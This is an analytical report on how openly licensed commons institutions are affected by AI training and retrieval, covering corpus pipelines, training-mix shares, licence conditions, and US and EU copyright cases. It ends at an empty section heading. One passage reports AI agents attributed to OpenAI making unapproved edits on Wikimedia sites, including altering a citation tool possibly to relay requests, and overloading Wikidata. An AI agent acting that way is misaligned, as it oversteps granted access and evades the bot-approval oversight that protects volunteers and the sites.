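# How openly licensed commons institutions should respond to AI data use

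## How openly licensed material reaches AI training data

A commons institution is an organisation that hosts, licenses or preserves material that anyone may reuse. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is the best known. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on trillions of words, and commons institutions hold much of the reference text, scholarship and source code they want. In response, the institutions can rely on their existing licences, write new ones, publish machine-readable refusals, block the programs that copy their pages, charge for bulk access, or publish collections made for training. How well these responses work depends on how the text gets from an institution's servers into a model.

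The institutions differ in what they host and who makes it. Encyclopedias such as Wikipedia host text that volunteers write and keep revising. Archives store what other people made. The Internet Archive keeps web pages and scanned books, and the preprint server arXiv keeps research papers. Code repositories hold software, and Software Heritage, a nonprofit project that began at the French research institute Inria, collects public source code from GitHub and many other hosts. Licensing bodies host very little. The main one, Creative Commons, writes standard licences that other people attach to their work, and it counts tens of billions of works under them. Language communities, the most loosely organized of these institutions, are speakers who build up text or recordings in their own language, such as the editors of the Welsh Wikipedia or the volunteers who read sentences aloud for Mozilla's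 Common Voice project.

### The common licences

Copyright law forbids most copying unless the owner agrees. An open licence is a standing permission to copy and adapt a work, sometimes on conditions. These are the usual ones:

- CC0 is strictly a waiver: the owner gives up all rights and places the work in the public domain. Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, uses it.
- CC BY permits any use, including commercial use, as long as the user credits the creator.
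- CC BY-SA adds share-alike (also known as copyleft): anyone who adapts the work must release the result under the same or a compatible licence. Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA.
- The NC variants permit noncommercial use only.
- The ND variants permit people to pass the work on, but only unaltered.
- The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known share-alike licence for software. Anyone who distributes a modified version of a GPL program must provide its source code under the GPL as well.

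Many advocates of open licensing do not count licences with NonCommercial (NC) or NoDerivatives (ND) conditions as open, because both conditions rule out ordinary kinds of reuse. Whether these conditions bind AI developers is a separate legal question, and Creative Commons itself holds that much AI use falls outside what its licences can govern.

### One article on its way into a model

Few developers document how they assemble a training corpus, the body of text from which a model learns. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Only three releases met the criterion for showing how the corpus divides among domains. All three were among the 14 that also publish training code and data, while the other 27 offer only the finished model.

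EU law now requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must name their crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically), list the large public datasets they used, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one of its strongest models and all of that model's later releases. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* scored 80 of these summaries and found vague and incomplete information in some of them. The actual proportions of training data are available only from open projects.

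*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the fullest account, with counts for each stage of the corpus built by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. A Wikipedia page, such as the English article on photosynthesis, can leave Wikipedia in two ways. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large sample of the web and gives the archives away, may capture the page. One two-week crawl covered 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). A developer can also download a dump, a file of the whole encyclopedia that Wikimedia publishes. Ai2 used both. It started from 104 Common Crawl archives reaching to the end of 2024 and added a March 2023 copy of the English and Simple English Wikipedias, with the markup stripped out and pages of 25 words or fewer removed. The dedicated Wikipedia text in a model from December 2025 was therefore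 well over two years old.

The next step is filtering. Ai2 began with 252.6 billion web documents and used rules to discard 84.6% of them, including spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repeated phrases. A language classifier then kept only documents containing English text. The photosynthesis article passes easily, but the classifier removes its Welsh counterpart regardless of quality.

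Then Ai2 removed duplicates in three passes. The first deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of what remained. The second compared short fingerprints of each text to find near-copies and deleted another 23%, keeping the version with the latest crawl date from each cluster. The third cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the corpus, but left at least one instance of each. Many websites republish Wikipedia articles, so if Common Crawl visited one of these mirrors after it last visited Wikipedia, the second pass would keep the mirror's copy and delete Wikipedia's.

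The developer's preferences enter most directly at the weighting stage. Ai2 sorted the surviving 9.7 billion documents into 24 topics, and each topic into 20 quality bands. It scored quality with a small classifier trained to treat chatbot conversations, instruction data and explanations written for a Reddit forum as good text, and ordinary web pages as bad text. To set the proportions, Ai2 trained many tiny models, each on a different blend, fitted a regression that predicts test scores from the blend, and searched for the blend with the best predicted score. The result heavily favoured science and software. Within a topic, the best pages could appear up to seven times, while the worst could be left out entirely.

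Finally, the mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token and adjusts its internal weights after every batch. Afterward, no file inside the model corresponds to the photosynthesis article, and deleting the page from Wikipedia does not change the model.

### How much of the mix comes from the commons

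*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) is the source for two of the three rows of published shares below, those for its own model, Soofi S, and for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which it uses for comparison.

| First pretraining mix | Encyclopedic | Scholarly | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.04% | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| Soofi S | 0.2% | 7.8% | 14.6% |
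| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.6% | 4.1% | 15.3% |

The figures in the scholarly column are approximate because Soofi S counts many kinds of PDF documents as academic. Other open models fall in a similar range. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that academic papers, together with some legal documents and patents, make up 16.7% of the first stage and 5.9% of the last. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that code makes up 12.0% of the mix for SmolLM3 and 6.1% for Marin.

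Encyclopedic text makes up a tiny share of every training mix in the table, but that share varies fifteenfold between the first row and the third. Wikipedia's size explains little of the difference, because developers can repeat a small source as often as they like or use only part of it. Droste and colleagues list every source with its multiplier. They count 10 billion tokens in English Wikipedia and use it five times, for a total of 50 billion. They give a pool of 2.2 trillion tokens of medium-quality web text a multiplier of zero, so none of it is used. In the later stage of Nemotron 3 Nano's pretraining, the encyclopedic share rises to 1.3%.

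Ai2, by contrast, used only 2.51 billion of its 3.69 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, while it repeated its code about three times, from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion. Its stated reason is that a small source, even a valuable one, may have no effect at pretraining scale and is more useful in the next stage, a shorter training run on selected text. For that stage, Ai2 used another company's model to turn Wikipedia passages into questions and answers. The final selection included 3 billion tokens of these, more than the Wikipedia text in the main mix.

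Repetition has limits. *Manacá-1B* (2026), about a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a corpus of only 20.1 billion tokens, with the Portuguese Wikipedia as one of three sources. Its developers trained for about two passes over the corpus, citing earlier work in which repeated text was nearly as useful as fresh text for up to about four passes. Ai2 capped any one domain at roughly four to seven copies. Still, a developer who wants Wikipedia to count for more can copy the file again without needing anything new from Wikimedia, which weakens an institution's bargaining position. Share of tokens is also a poor guide to a source's value, given how few tokens Wikipedia has to begin with.

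### Several routes for the same text

The Wikipedia article on photosynthesis could have reached the training data by at least five routes. Two are Common Crawl and Wikipedia's official dump. A third is the developer's own crawler, such as Ai2's AI2Bot, which gathered 238 million PDFs, mostly from academic sites. AI2Bot obeys robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may fetch from a website. A fourth is a paid feed, such as the one Wikimedia sells to large customers through Wikimedia Enterprise. The fifth is copies made by other people, including mirrors, quotations, translations, and previously packaged datasets.

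Much material arrives by that last route. Ai2 took its Wikipedia text from its own older collection, Dolma. Its arXiv papers in LaTeX came from a dataset that had copied them from another dataset, with a cutoff of April 2023. Its code came from a filtered version of The Stack v2, whose builders had drawn on Software Heritage's archive. None of these copies required a new request to the site where the text first appeared. The largest single source of code for Soofi S is a collection of tutorials, documentation and question-and-answer threads that Nvidia recovered from Common Crawl. Droste and colleagues used this collection three times over, and deleting a project from GitHub does not remove the tutorials that quote it.

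Old archives are the other reason that closing one route seldom removes a text. Common Crawl respects a site's refusal only at the time of crawling, and its archives go back to 2008. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of also deleting archived pages from sites that have since refused. This removed 8% of the tokens (words or word pieces) in a well-known web corpus. They then searched for documents sharing a run of 50 tokens with *The New York Times*, which blocks AI crawlers. The proportion of such documents fell by only about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining documents they inspected by hand were articles republished on other sites.

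A newspaper would regard those copies as a leak, but Wikipedia's licence invites anyone to republish its articles, so more copies are very likely. When a route is closed, the developer keeps the old version but misses later corrections and new articles until a mirror or a new dataset supplies them.

### Training, retrieval and browsing

AI developers also use the commons for retrieval, which people often confuse with training. In retrieval, when a user asks a question, software fetches a page and places it in the model's prompt. The text never enters the model's weights, and the answer may link to the source. An institution can stop retrieval the same day by refusing the requests, but it can't undo training that has already happened.

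The newest use is browsing by agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps by opening pages, running searches and sometimes filling in forms. An agent may make far more requests than a person would, and it can write as well as read. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported heavy traffic and unapproved edits from agents it attributes to OpenAI. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), the agents made millions of automated requests, mostly to Wikidata and to Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's media library. The foundation suspects that this load contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. The agents also edited wiki pages without the approval that Wikimedia requires of bots. Most of these were test edits in areas that ordinary readers do not see, but a few changed the settings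 of a citation tool, possibly to use it as a relay for fetching data from other sites. A licence does little to prevent these harms, because the traffic and edits cause them whether or not the agents copy anything.

### Quality, diversity and alignment-relevant content

Quality is one of three criteria for comparing the institutions' responses. It means how much a text improves a model that trains on it, which developers measure with tests. Ai2, for example, continued training a model on 10 billion tokens, some from a candidate source and the rest from ordinary web text, and compared the result with a run on web text alone. One candidate source, a set of Wikipedia questions and answers, raised scores on a group of question-answering tests by nearly two points. This is narrower than what a reader means by quality, since good writing doesn't count unless it raises test scores.

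Diversity means the spread of a corpus across languages, subjects, formats and points of view. Filtering for quality can reduce it, as Ai2's English-only filter does. Earlier audits that Islam and Zaman review found that one filter removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities. Scarcity makes the problem worse outside English. Droste and colleagues had so little good German web text that they repeated their best pool more than eight times and filled the rest partly with machine-translated text. *Apertus* (2025), about a multilingual Swiss model, lists 33 billion tokens of cleaned Wikipedia, nine times what Ai2 had, presumably because the data includes many language editions.

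Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and alignment-relevant content is text that shapes such behaviour: writing about how AI acts, moral argument, reasoned dispute of the kind found on Wikipedia's talk pages, corrections of falsehoods, and hazardous knowledge. The amount of such text is an especially poor guide to its effect on a model. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) used a training mix of about 12 million tokens, based on 934 cases from scientific papers and roughly one two-hundredth the size of the Wikipedia text in Ai2's main mix. It shifted models from several families towards weighing human, ecological and AI welfare together. But this training came after ordinary pretraining, when a concentrated dose probably has more effect than the same pages scattered through trillions of tokens. Amount is also a poor guide to the value of hazardous knowledge, because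 leaving a page out of the corpus may make a model safer.

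## What existing open licences require of AI developers

Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA, but a developer who trains on it owes the volunteers credit, and perhaps a model under the same licence, only if the developer needed the licence to use the text. Copyright reserves certain acts to the owner of a work, chiefly copying it, adapting it and making it public, and an open licence permits those acts on certain conditions. Anyone who may lawfully do the same thing without permission does not have to meet the conditions. A critic who quotes two sentences of the photosynthesis article, or a teacher who retells its facts, has no duty under the licence.

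Under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, users need not comply with the terms where a copyright exception covers what they do. Version 3 of the GPL also acknowledges fair use. A complaint against an AI developer can therefore succeed only if the developer copied something that copyright protects, which excludes facts and ideas, and no exception covers the copying. The developer must also have done what triggers the licence condition, which for most open licences means giving something to other people.

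| Licence | Condition, and what triggers it | Does training a model in private trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Give credit when sharing the work or an adaptation with the public | No |
| CC BY-SA | Give credit, and use the same licence for any adaptation shared with the public | No |
| NC variants | Copy and share for noncommercial purposes only | Yes, if the purpose is commercial |
| ND variants | Do not share adaptations | No |
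| GPL | Provide source code when giving others a copy of the program or of a version based on it | No |

Even if no copyright exception covers the training, only the noncommercial condition binds a company that trains a model and keeps it on its own machines. Offering the model to the public as a chatbot changes little under version 3 of the GPL, which does not count letting people use a program over a network as distribution unless they receive a copy. A company that releases its model's weights for download, however, does hand over copies of the model.

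Wikipedia's licence is also hard to enforce, because volunteers keep the copyright in what they write and the Wikimedia Foundation only hosts it. In the United States, only the owner of a copyright, or of an exclusive right under it, can sue for infringement. An article with several hundred editors therefore has no obvious plaintiff, whereas a publisher that takes over its authors' rights can sue in its own name.

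### Training under American fair use

Fair use is a defence to a claim of copyright infringement. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it transforms the original into something new; the nature of the original work; how much of the work the defendant used; and the effect on the market for the work. Because judges weigh these factors case by case, no single ruling settles whether all AI training is fair use.

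In June 2025, two judges in the same federal court in California ruled on whether training AI on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was, as was scanning print copies Anthropic had bought. He did not excuse the permanent library Anthropic had built from pirate sites, and the company later settled those claims for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but mainly because the thirteen authors had brought too little evidence of harm. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful because AI-generated books could crowd out human ones, a theory lawyers now call market dilution.

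Neither case helps commons institutions much. The claim that cost Anthropic money was about how it obtained the books, and Wikipedia already lets anyone download a complete copy for free. Market dilution is also a poor fit because Wikipedia doesn't sell copies, so a judge would have to count the loss of readers, editors and donors as market harm. There is some basis for doing so in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about free software for model railways, where a federal appeals court recognised that people who license their work openly have economic interests even when no money changes hands.

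In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit ruled against the developer in the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross wanted to build a legal search engine that answered plain questions with passages from judicial opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for it and took many of their questions from headnotes, the short statements of law that Westlaw's editors attach to each case. The trial judge found that any reasonable juror would have to find that the contractors had copied 2,243 headnotes. Ross had advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched to it. The judges called it "an ordinary copyright case" about a direct competitor that used the material for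 a highly similar purpose.

The judges also stressed that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing passages. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nonetheless expect others to test the reasoning in pending generative AI cases almost at once. For Wikipedia, the closest parallel is a service that answers encyclopedic questions so that people don't need to open the encyclopedia. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a sentence when its idea can be put in only a few ways. Encyclopedias contain many such sentences. A rule that protects headnotes gives Wikipedia's volunteers slightly more text to license, but it also slightly raises their risk of infringement when they summarise other people's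 work.

The next large test is the group of lawsuits by newspapers, authors and publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Both sides have asked Stein to rule without a trial. The last replies were due on 6 November 2026, with no hearing date set, according to the law firm REVERA's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*. Outsiders have filed 56 briefs. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, sorts them into 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. At least 44 discuss market dilution. The United States (2026) filed its own statement in favour of fair use for training, arguing that a mistaken reading of the doctrine would hold back scientific progress. It wants courts to judge training separately from a chatbot's output, as Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training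 in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, broadly agrees because he considers training a "non-expressive" use, in which the machine extracts patterns and no reader enjoys the copied text as text.

Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), from a blog sympathetic to copyright owners, argues that a court should also count what society loses when the sources weaken, with Wikipedia as its example. This is a reasonable policy argument, but it fits poorly with the Wikimedia Foundation's own position that training is probably fair use.

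### Training under the European exceptions

EU law leaves less to judges' discretion. The 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, including libraries and archives, that mine works for scientific research. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, if they have lawful access to the work and the owner has not reserved the right to mine it, usually through an opt-out. An open licence is hard to read as such a reservation, because of the clause saying that its terms do not apply where an exception covers the use.

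The first notable test of the research exception concerned LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes large datasets of links to captioned images. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while building a dataset. According to REVERA, the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because the research exception in Article 3 covered the copying, and it left open whether the general exception in Article 4 did too. Hamburg's higher court upheld the result in December 2025 and also accepted the general exception.

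*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and repeated them in chatbot answers. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) accepted that training involves copying protected works but concluded that Article 4 generally permits it. He found no reason to change this reading under the three-step test. That treaty rule requires an exception to be confined to special cases, not to conflict with normal exploitation of the work, and not to unreasonably prejudice the owner.

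His view of training is clear but carries limited weight. He advised the court to reject the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles, and he called some of his remarks on them provisional. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) also argues that training may involve reproduction, so the dispute is about what the exception covers. Before the opinion came out, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the court to be cautious and warned of a licensing economy that would favour multinational companies (*Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*).

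These exceptions allow copying for analysis but not publishing the copies. A group that wants to release a training corpus containing whole articles therefore needs another legal basis, which CC BY or CC BY-SA provides. Publishing the corpus counts as sharing the works, so the licence's attribution condition applies in full. LAION avoided this problem by releasing links to images instead of the images themselves.

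### Whether a model inherits a share-alike licence

Some advocates of free software and free culture argue that a model trained on share-alike material should itself be share-alike. The argument holds only if training requires permission, which so far it mostly does not under American and European law. The model must also be an adaptation of the text, or at least contain a copy of it, and the developer must share the model with others.

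Calling the model an adaptation is the weakest step. CC BY-SA 4.0 defines adapted material as material derived from the licensed work, in which that work is "translated, altered, arranged, transformed, or otherwise modified" in a way that needs permission. A French translation of the photosynthesis article meets that definition because a reader can find the article's expression in it. For most articles, no one could recover any passage from a model's weights. In an early *Kadrey* ruling in November 2023, Chhabria called the claim that Meta's models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books "nonsensical".

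Memorised text is a better argument. Models sometimes reproduce long passages word for word. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that some scholars reasonably treat such a model as a copy in its own right. Courts have divided on it:

- In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in November 2025, the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT returned in response to simple prompts. The judges held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, that this was a reproduction, and that the text and data mining exception did not excuse it, because storing a work goes beyond analysing it. The ruling was open to appeal.
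- In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in the same month, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the photographs.
- In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in August 2024, a California judge let artists pursue the theory that an image model holds compressed copies of their work. He did not decide whether it was true.

In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office partly agreed with the Munich court, finding a strong argument that copying a model's weights also copies whatever the model has memorised. The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the model in Munich reproduced lyrics almost in full, while the agreed facts in London were that the model stored no pictures. How much a given model has memorised is a question of evidence and varies from passage to passage.

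Models are more likely to memorise Wikipedia than most other sources. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) showed that a model is more likely to reproduce a passage the more often that passage appears in its training data. Mirror sites add copies of Wikipedia's articles to the web, and some developers, including Droste and colleagues, deliberately repeat the encyclopedia in training. Removing duplicates from the web text does not reduce this deliberate repetition.

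If a court found a thousand Wikipedia paragraphs inside a downloadable model, Wikipedia's CC BY-SA licence still wouldn't make the whole model share-alike. Creative Commons licences distinguish an adaptation from a collection, which contains the work unaltered alongside other things. Someone who puts a CC BY-SA article in an anthology must credit it and keep that article under its licence, but may license the other chapters as they please. By the same logic, the developer would have to credit the thousand paragraphs but would have no such obligation for the rest of the model. Even that would be difficult, because developers can't easily list what their models have memorised.

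The GPL reaches further, applying to a whole program when someone combines GPL code with other code, but not when separate programs are merely stored on the same disk. Nobody has settled whether a model's weights are more like the combined program or the separate ones. If the whole model did fall under the GPL, the developer would have to provide its source, which the licence defines as the preferred form for making modifications. That might mean the weights, since people adapt models by training them further. It might also mean the training data and code, which hardly any commercial developer would release.

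The argument also implies that nobody could lawfully distribute a general model. Such a model trains on code under mutually incompatible versions of the GPL, and on newspapers and books under no open licence. If the model adapts all of these works, no single licence could satisfy all the owners. A court that reached this conclusion would normally award damages or order the developer to stop, and would be unlikely to order the developer to open the model.

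### The GitHub Copilot case

Programmers have tried to enforce open licences against an AI product without relying on any of these theories. In November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in California over GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Copilot originally ran on an OpenAI model trained on public code. The programmers' code was under several open source licences, both permissive ones and the GPL, all of which require a copyright notice or credit. They complained that Copilot repeated their code without the required notice or credit.

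The programmers who sued over Copilot claimed that the companies had breached contract by breaking the terms of the open source licences, and had violated a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing copyright notices. They did not claim copyright infringement itself, which kept fair use largely out of the case. In the summer of 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim about notices because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, but he let the contract claim continue. That September he sent the question of identical copies to the federal appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit, and paused the rest of the case, so the contract claim went no further in his court.

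Whether the law requires an identical copy matters because language models tend to rewrite as they repeat, changing variable names or the order of lines. If it does, a credit condition fails for these altered copies, which is how models most often use other people's code. GitHub has dealt with part of the complaint by letting Copilot users block suggestions that match public code, or see where the matching code comes from and which licence it carries. That is roughly what the licences require, although GitHub offers it as a product feature and not as a legal duty.

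### Whether stricter licences help

Some people who share work openly have responded to AI by choosing a licence with more conditions. Creative Commons advises against this in most cases, for reasons that go back to a 2019 dispute. That year, reporters revealed that IBM had built a dataset for face recognition research, largely from photographs posted to Flickr under Creative Commons licences, and that many of the people pictured did not know. Creative Commons replied that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy", as it recalls in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026). The person shown in a portrait generally has no copyright in it, because the photographer owns it.

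HOLO's *Creative Commons Licenses Feed Biometric Datasets, Adam Harvey Warns* quotes the artist Adam Harvey, who has traced the photographs in such datasets, pointing out that ordinary copyright at least forbids people to redistribute an image file, whereas a Creative Commons licence permits it. The licence makes the dataset easier to pass around, though it does not cause the harm. His point applies equally to text corpora, where the same permission makes open research possible.

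Creative Commons argued in *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) that licence conditions apply to machine reuse only in some cases, because copyright often permits training. In September 2026 it reviewed its advice on choosing a licence and left it almost unchanged, still recommending the most flexible licence that meets the sharer's goals (*Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, 2026). *CC License Guidance* warns that a stricter licence may limit human reuse without preventing AI use, and that the only way to guarantee no AI use is not to share the work. Creative Commons is also developing preference signals, a separate scheme for people who want an option between sharing openly and not sharing.

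Some scholarly publishers have moved the other way, from CC BY to CC BY-NC-ND for their open access articles, for a commercial reason. A publisher that holds its authors' exclusive rights can put an article online for free under NC-ND terms and remain the only party able to sell permission for commercial uses, including AI. Under CC BY, which already permits commercial use, it can sell only convenience.

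Adding a NoDerivatives condition to a paper's licence does little to restrict AI use, because the condition covers only adaptations that someone shares. NonCommercial would bind a company when it copied the paper for training, if it needed permission to do so. In the EU a separate opt-out would restrict training more effectively, and in the United States neither condition matters if training is fair use. The effects on people are more certain. NoDerivatives stops anyone from publishing a translation without permission, and Wikimedia Commons does not accept files under either condition, so editors can no longer copy the paper's diagrams into an encyclopedia article. A stricter licence also mostly keeps the paper from the more careful developers, because they filter their corpora by licence and others do not.

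### Retrieval and the Wikimedia Foundation's brief

The same test gives a different result for retrieval, because the chatbot may repeat parts of the page it has just fetched. The user then sees a particular author's expression and may no longer have a reason to visit the source.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar set out when a chatbot's use of an article is an infringement in the EU. He considered whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and whether its answer only relates the article's facts or reuses its wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. He held the chatbot's provider responsible where such use is inherent in its business model, or where the provider has taken no credible and effective measures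 against it.

In the case, Like Company complained about a Gemini summary of its article on a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the summary described a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention. Szpunar thought this summary probably did not infringe. But he rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly licensed them to chatbots, and he noted that paraphrasing alone does not rule out infringement.

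Wikipedia could not bring Like Company's claim, which relies on a special right for press publishers. The directive limits that right to collections of mainly journalistic work that a publisher controls. As a volunteer-written encyclopedia, Wikipedia would have to rely on ordinary copyright, which separates facts from wording in much the same way. Its licence would then matter more for AI answers than it does for training. An answer can explain in new words how chlorophyll absorbs light without permission or credit, but repeating a paragraph of the article requires permission, which CC BY-SA grants on condition that the answer credits the source and carries the same licence.

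On 29 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked Judge Stein of the New York court for leave to file a brief in support of neither party. According to Rijo's *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (2026), the Foundation thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. It also argues that copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" in copyright law. Stein had not accepted the brief when Rijo wrote, four days after the filing.

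Publishers have reason to dislike two of these three positions, because they want training itself to require a licence and want to hold OpenAI liable from the moment it copied their pages. In one of the supporting briefs Kang describes, the Association of American Publishers warned of "the flood of AI-generated books" built on its members' work. In the publishers' view, the Foundation concedes the stage at which most of the copying happens because its own text was already free. But the Foundation's view of scraping is useful to commons institutions, because web archives and many research projects begin by copying pages.

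Developers will dispute the position on retrieval. Search engines have long shown short extracts from pages, and American courts have treated that as fair use. Developers can present a chatbot that names and links its sources as a better search engine. The credit condition also gives developers a reason to fetch fewer pages if an answer built from a fetched page must carry Wikipedia's licence but the same answer from the model's weights need not. Readers would then get more outdated answers with no link to the article.

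The Foundation also needs any ruling on outputs to be narrow. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of novels infringed their authors' rights. Sag, in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, reads the order as suggesting that even short summaries of popular fiction very probably infringe unless fair use protects them, and warns of what that would mean for Wikipedia's articles. A rule strict enough to stop every chatbot from summarising a book would also apply to volunteers who write plot sections.

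If Stein accepts the Foundation's position, developers could keep training on Wikipedia and any other lawfully obtained text, whatever its licence. But services that answer with fetched pages would have to give credit, paraphrase more thoroughly, or choose sources under CC0, which imposes no conditions.

A ruling that training needs permission would change corpora far more, and would probably raise the value of openly licensed text. Developers could train on CC BY or CC BY-SA material without negotiating with anyone, and training in private would not trigger the licences' conditions. Wikipedia and CC BY journals would make up a larger share of training data, articles under noncommercial licences would drop out of commercial corpora, and most of the remaining text would come from owners who agreed to sell it. This would favour the largest developers, as Mezei and colleagues fear, and leave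 smaller ones with a narrower range of text.

If the court excuses both training and retrieval, open licences will still bind people who republish the works, including those who assemble public corpora. But companies that use those corpora will have almost no obligations under the licences, and any institution that wants credit or money from those companies will have to seek it by means other than copyright.

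## New licences with conditions on AI

Because existing open licences mostly do not bind AI developers, several groups have written new ones that mention AI. But the new clauses still have force only where copyright law requires permission, or where users must accept the terms as a contract before they receive the files.

### Why Creative Commons left its licences alone

Creative Commons was the obvious organisation to write a licence clause on AI, but in April 2026 it decided against a new version of its licences. Its *Update on CC Signals* gives a structural reason and a political one.

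Creative Commons licences deliberately cover only copyright and related rights, and do not allow extra restrictions on uses outside that scope. Under the organisation's trademark policy, a photographer who publishes a picture as "CC BY, no AI training" can no longer present it as a Creative Commons work. The rule lets anyone who sees the CC BY mark rely on the standard terms. It also helps corpus builders, because a program that sorts millions of pages by licence can recognise a standard mark but not each owner's additions.

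The political reason is that people who use the licences disagree, perhaps irreconcilably, about trying to control AI uses that copyright does not cover. Some regard any such attempt as a betrayal of open sharing, and others as essential. A new version would also not have changed the terms of works already licensed, because the licences are irrevocable. Creative Commons is instead drafting a separate contract for bulk access, which Hollich (2026), in *Keeping the Internet Human*, expects to reach public testing in early 2027.

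### Licences that forbid certain uses

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, gives the usual permission to copy, modify and share a model, program or dataset, but prohibits certain uses. Typical prohibitions cover surveillance and crime prediction. Recipients must usually impose the same restrictions on anyone they pass the work to. Restrictions can also be specific to the work. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) gives the example of a model that identifies bacterial diseases, released on condition that nobody relies on it alone for a diagnosis.

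The people who attach these conditions are mostly those who release models. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined more than 170,000 model repositories and found that such licences were becoming more common but had no single standard. It warned that the lack of a standard would confuse users. For scholarly text, *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) proposes an "NT" (no train) condition, but concedes that enforcement would be uncertain while developers keep their training datasets private.

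Suppose volunteers write a code library that removes background noise from speech recordings, and release it under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) that forbids surveillance. The ban on surveillance binds a security firm that copies the library into a phone-tapping system. It does not restrict a company that trains a coding assistant on the library, because training is not surveillance. If a customer later uses the assistant to write a surveillance tool, that tool will probably contain none of the volunteers' code. To prevent this, the volunteers would have to forbid training, and that clause would fail wherever the law allows training without permission.

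The volunteers would also struggle to notice a breach, since the security firm runs the library on its own machines. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that people who publish under these licences lack adequate means of checking whether users comply. Even with proof, the volunteers would face a richer opponent. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for such licences, warned of this imbalance and also predicted that company lawyers would examine every licence with use restrictions. Careful firms will therefore tend to pick another noise-removal library, and the clause will mostly deter people the volunteers did not object to.

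### Copyleft that extends to the model

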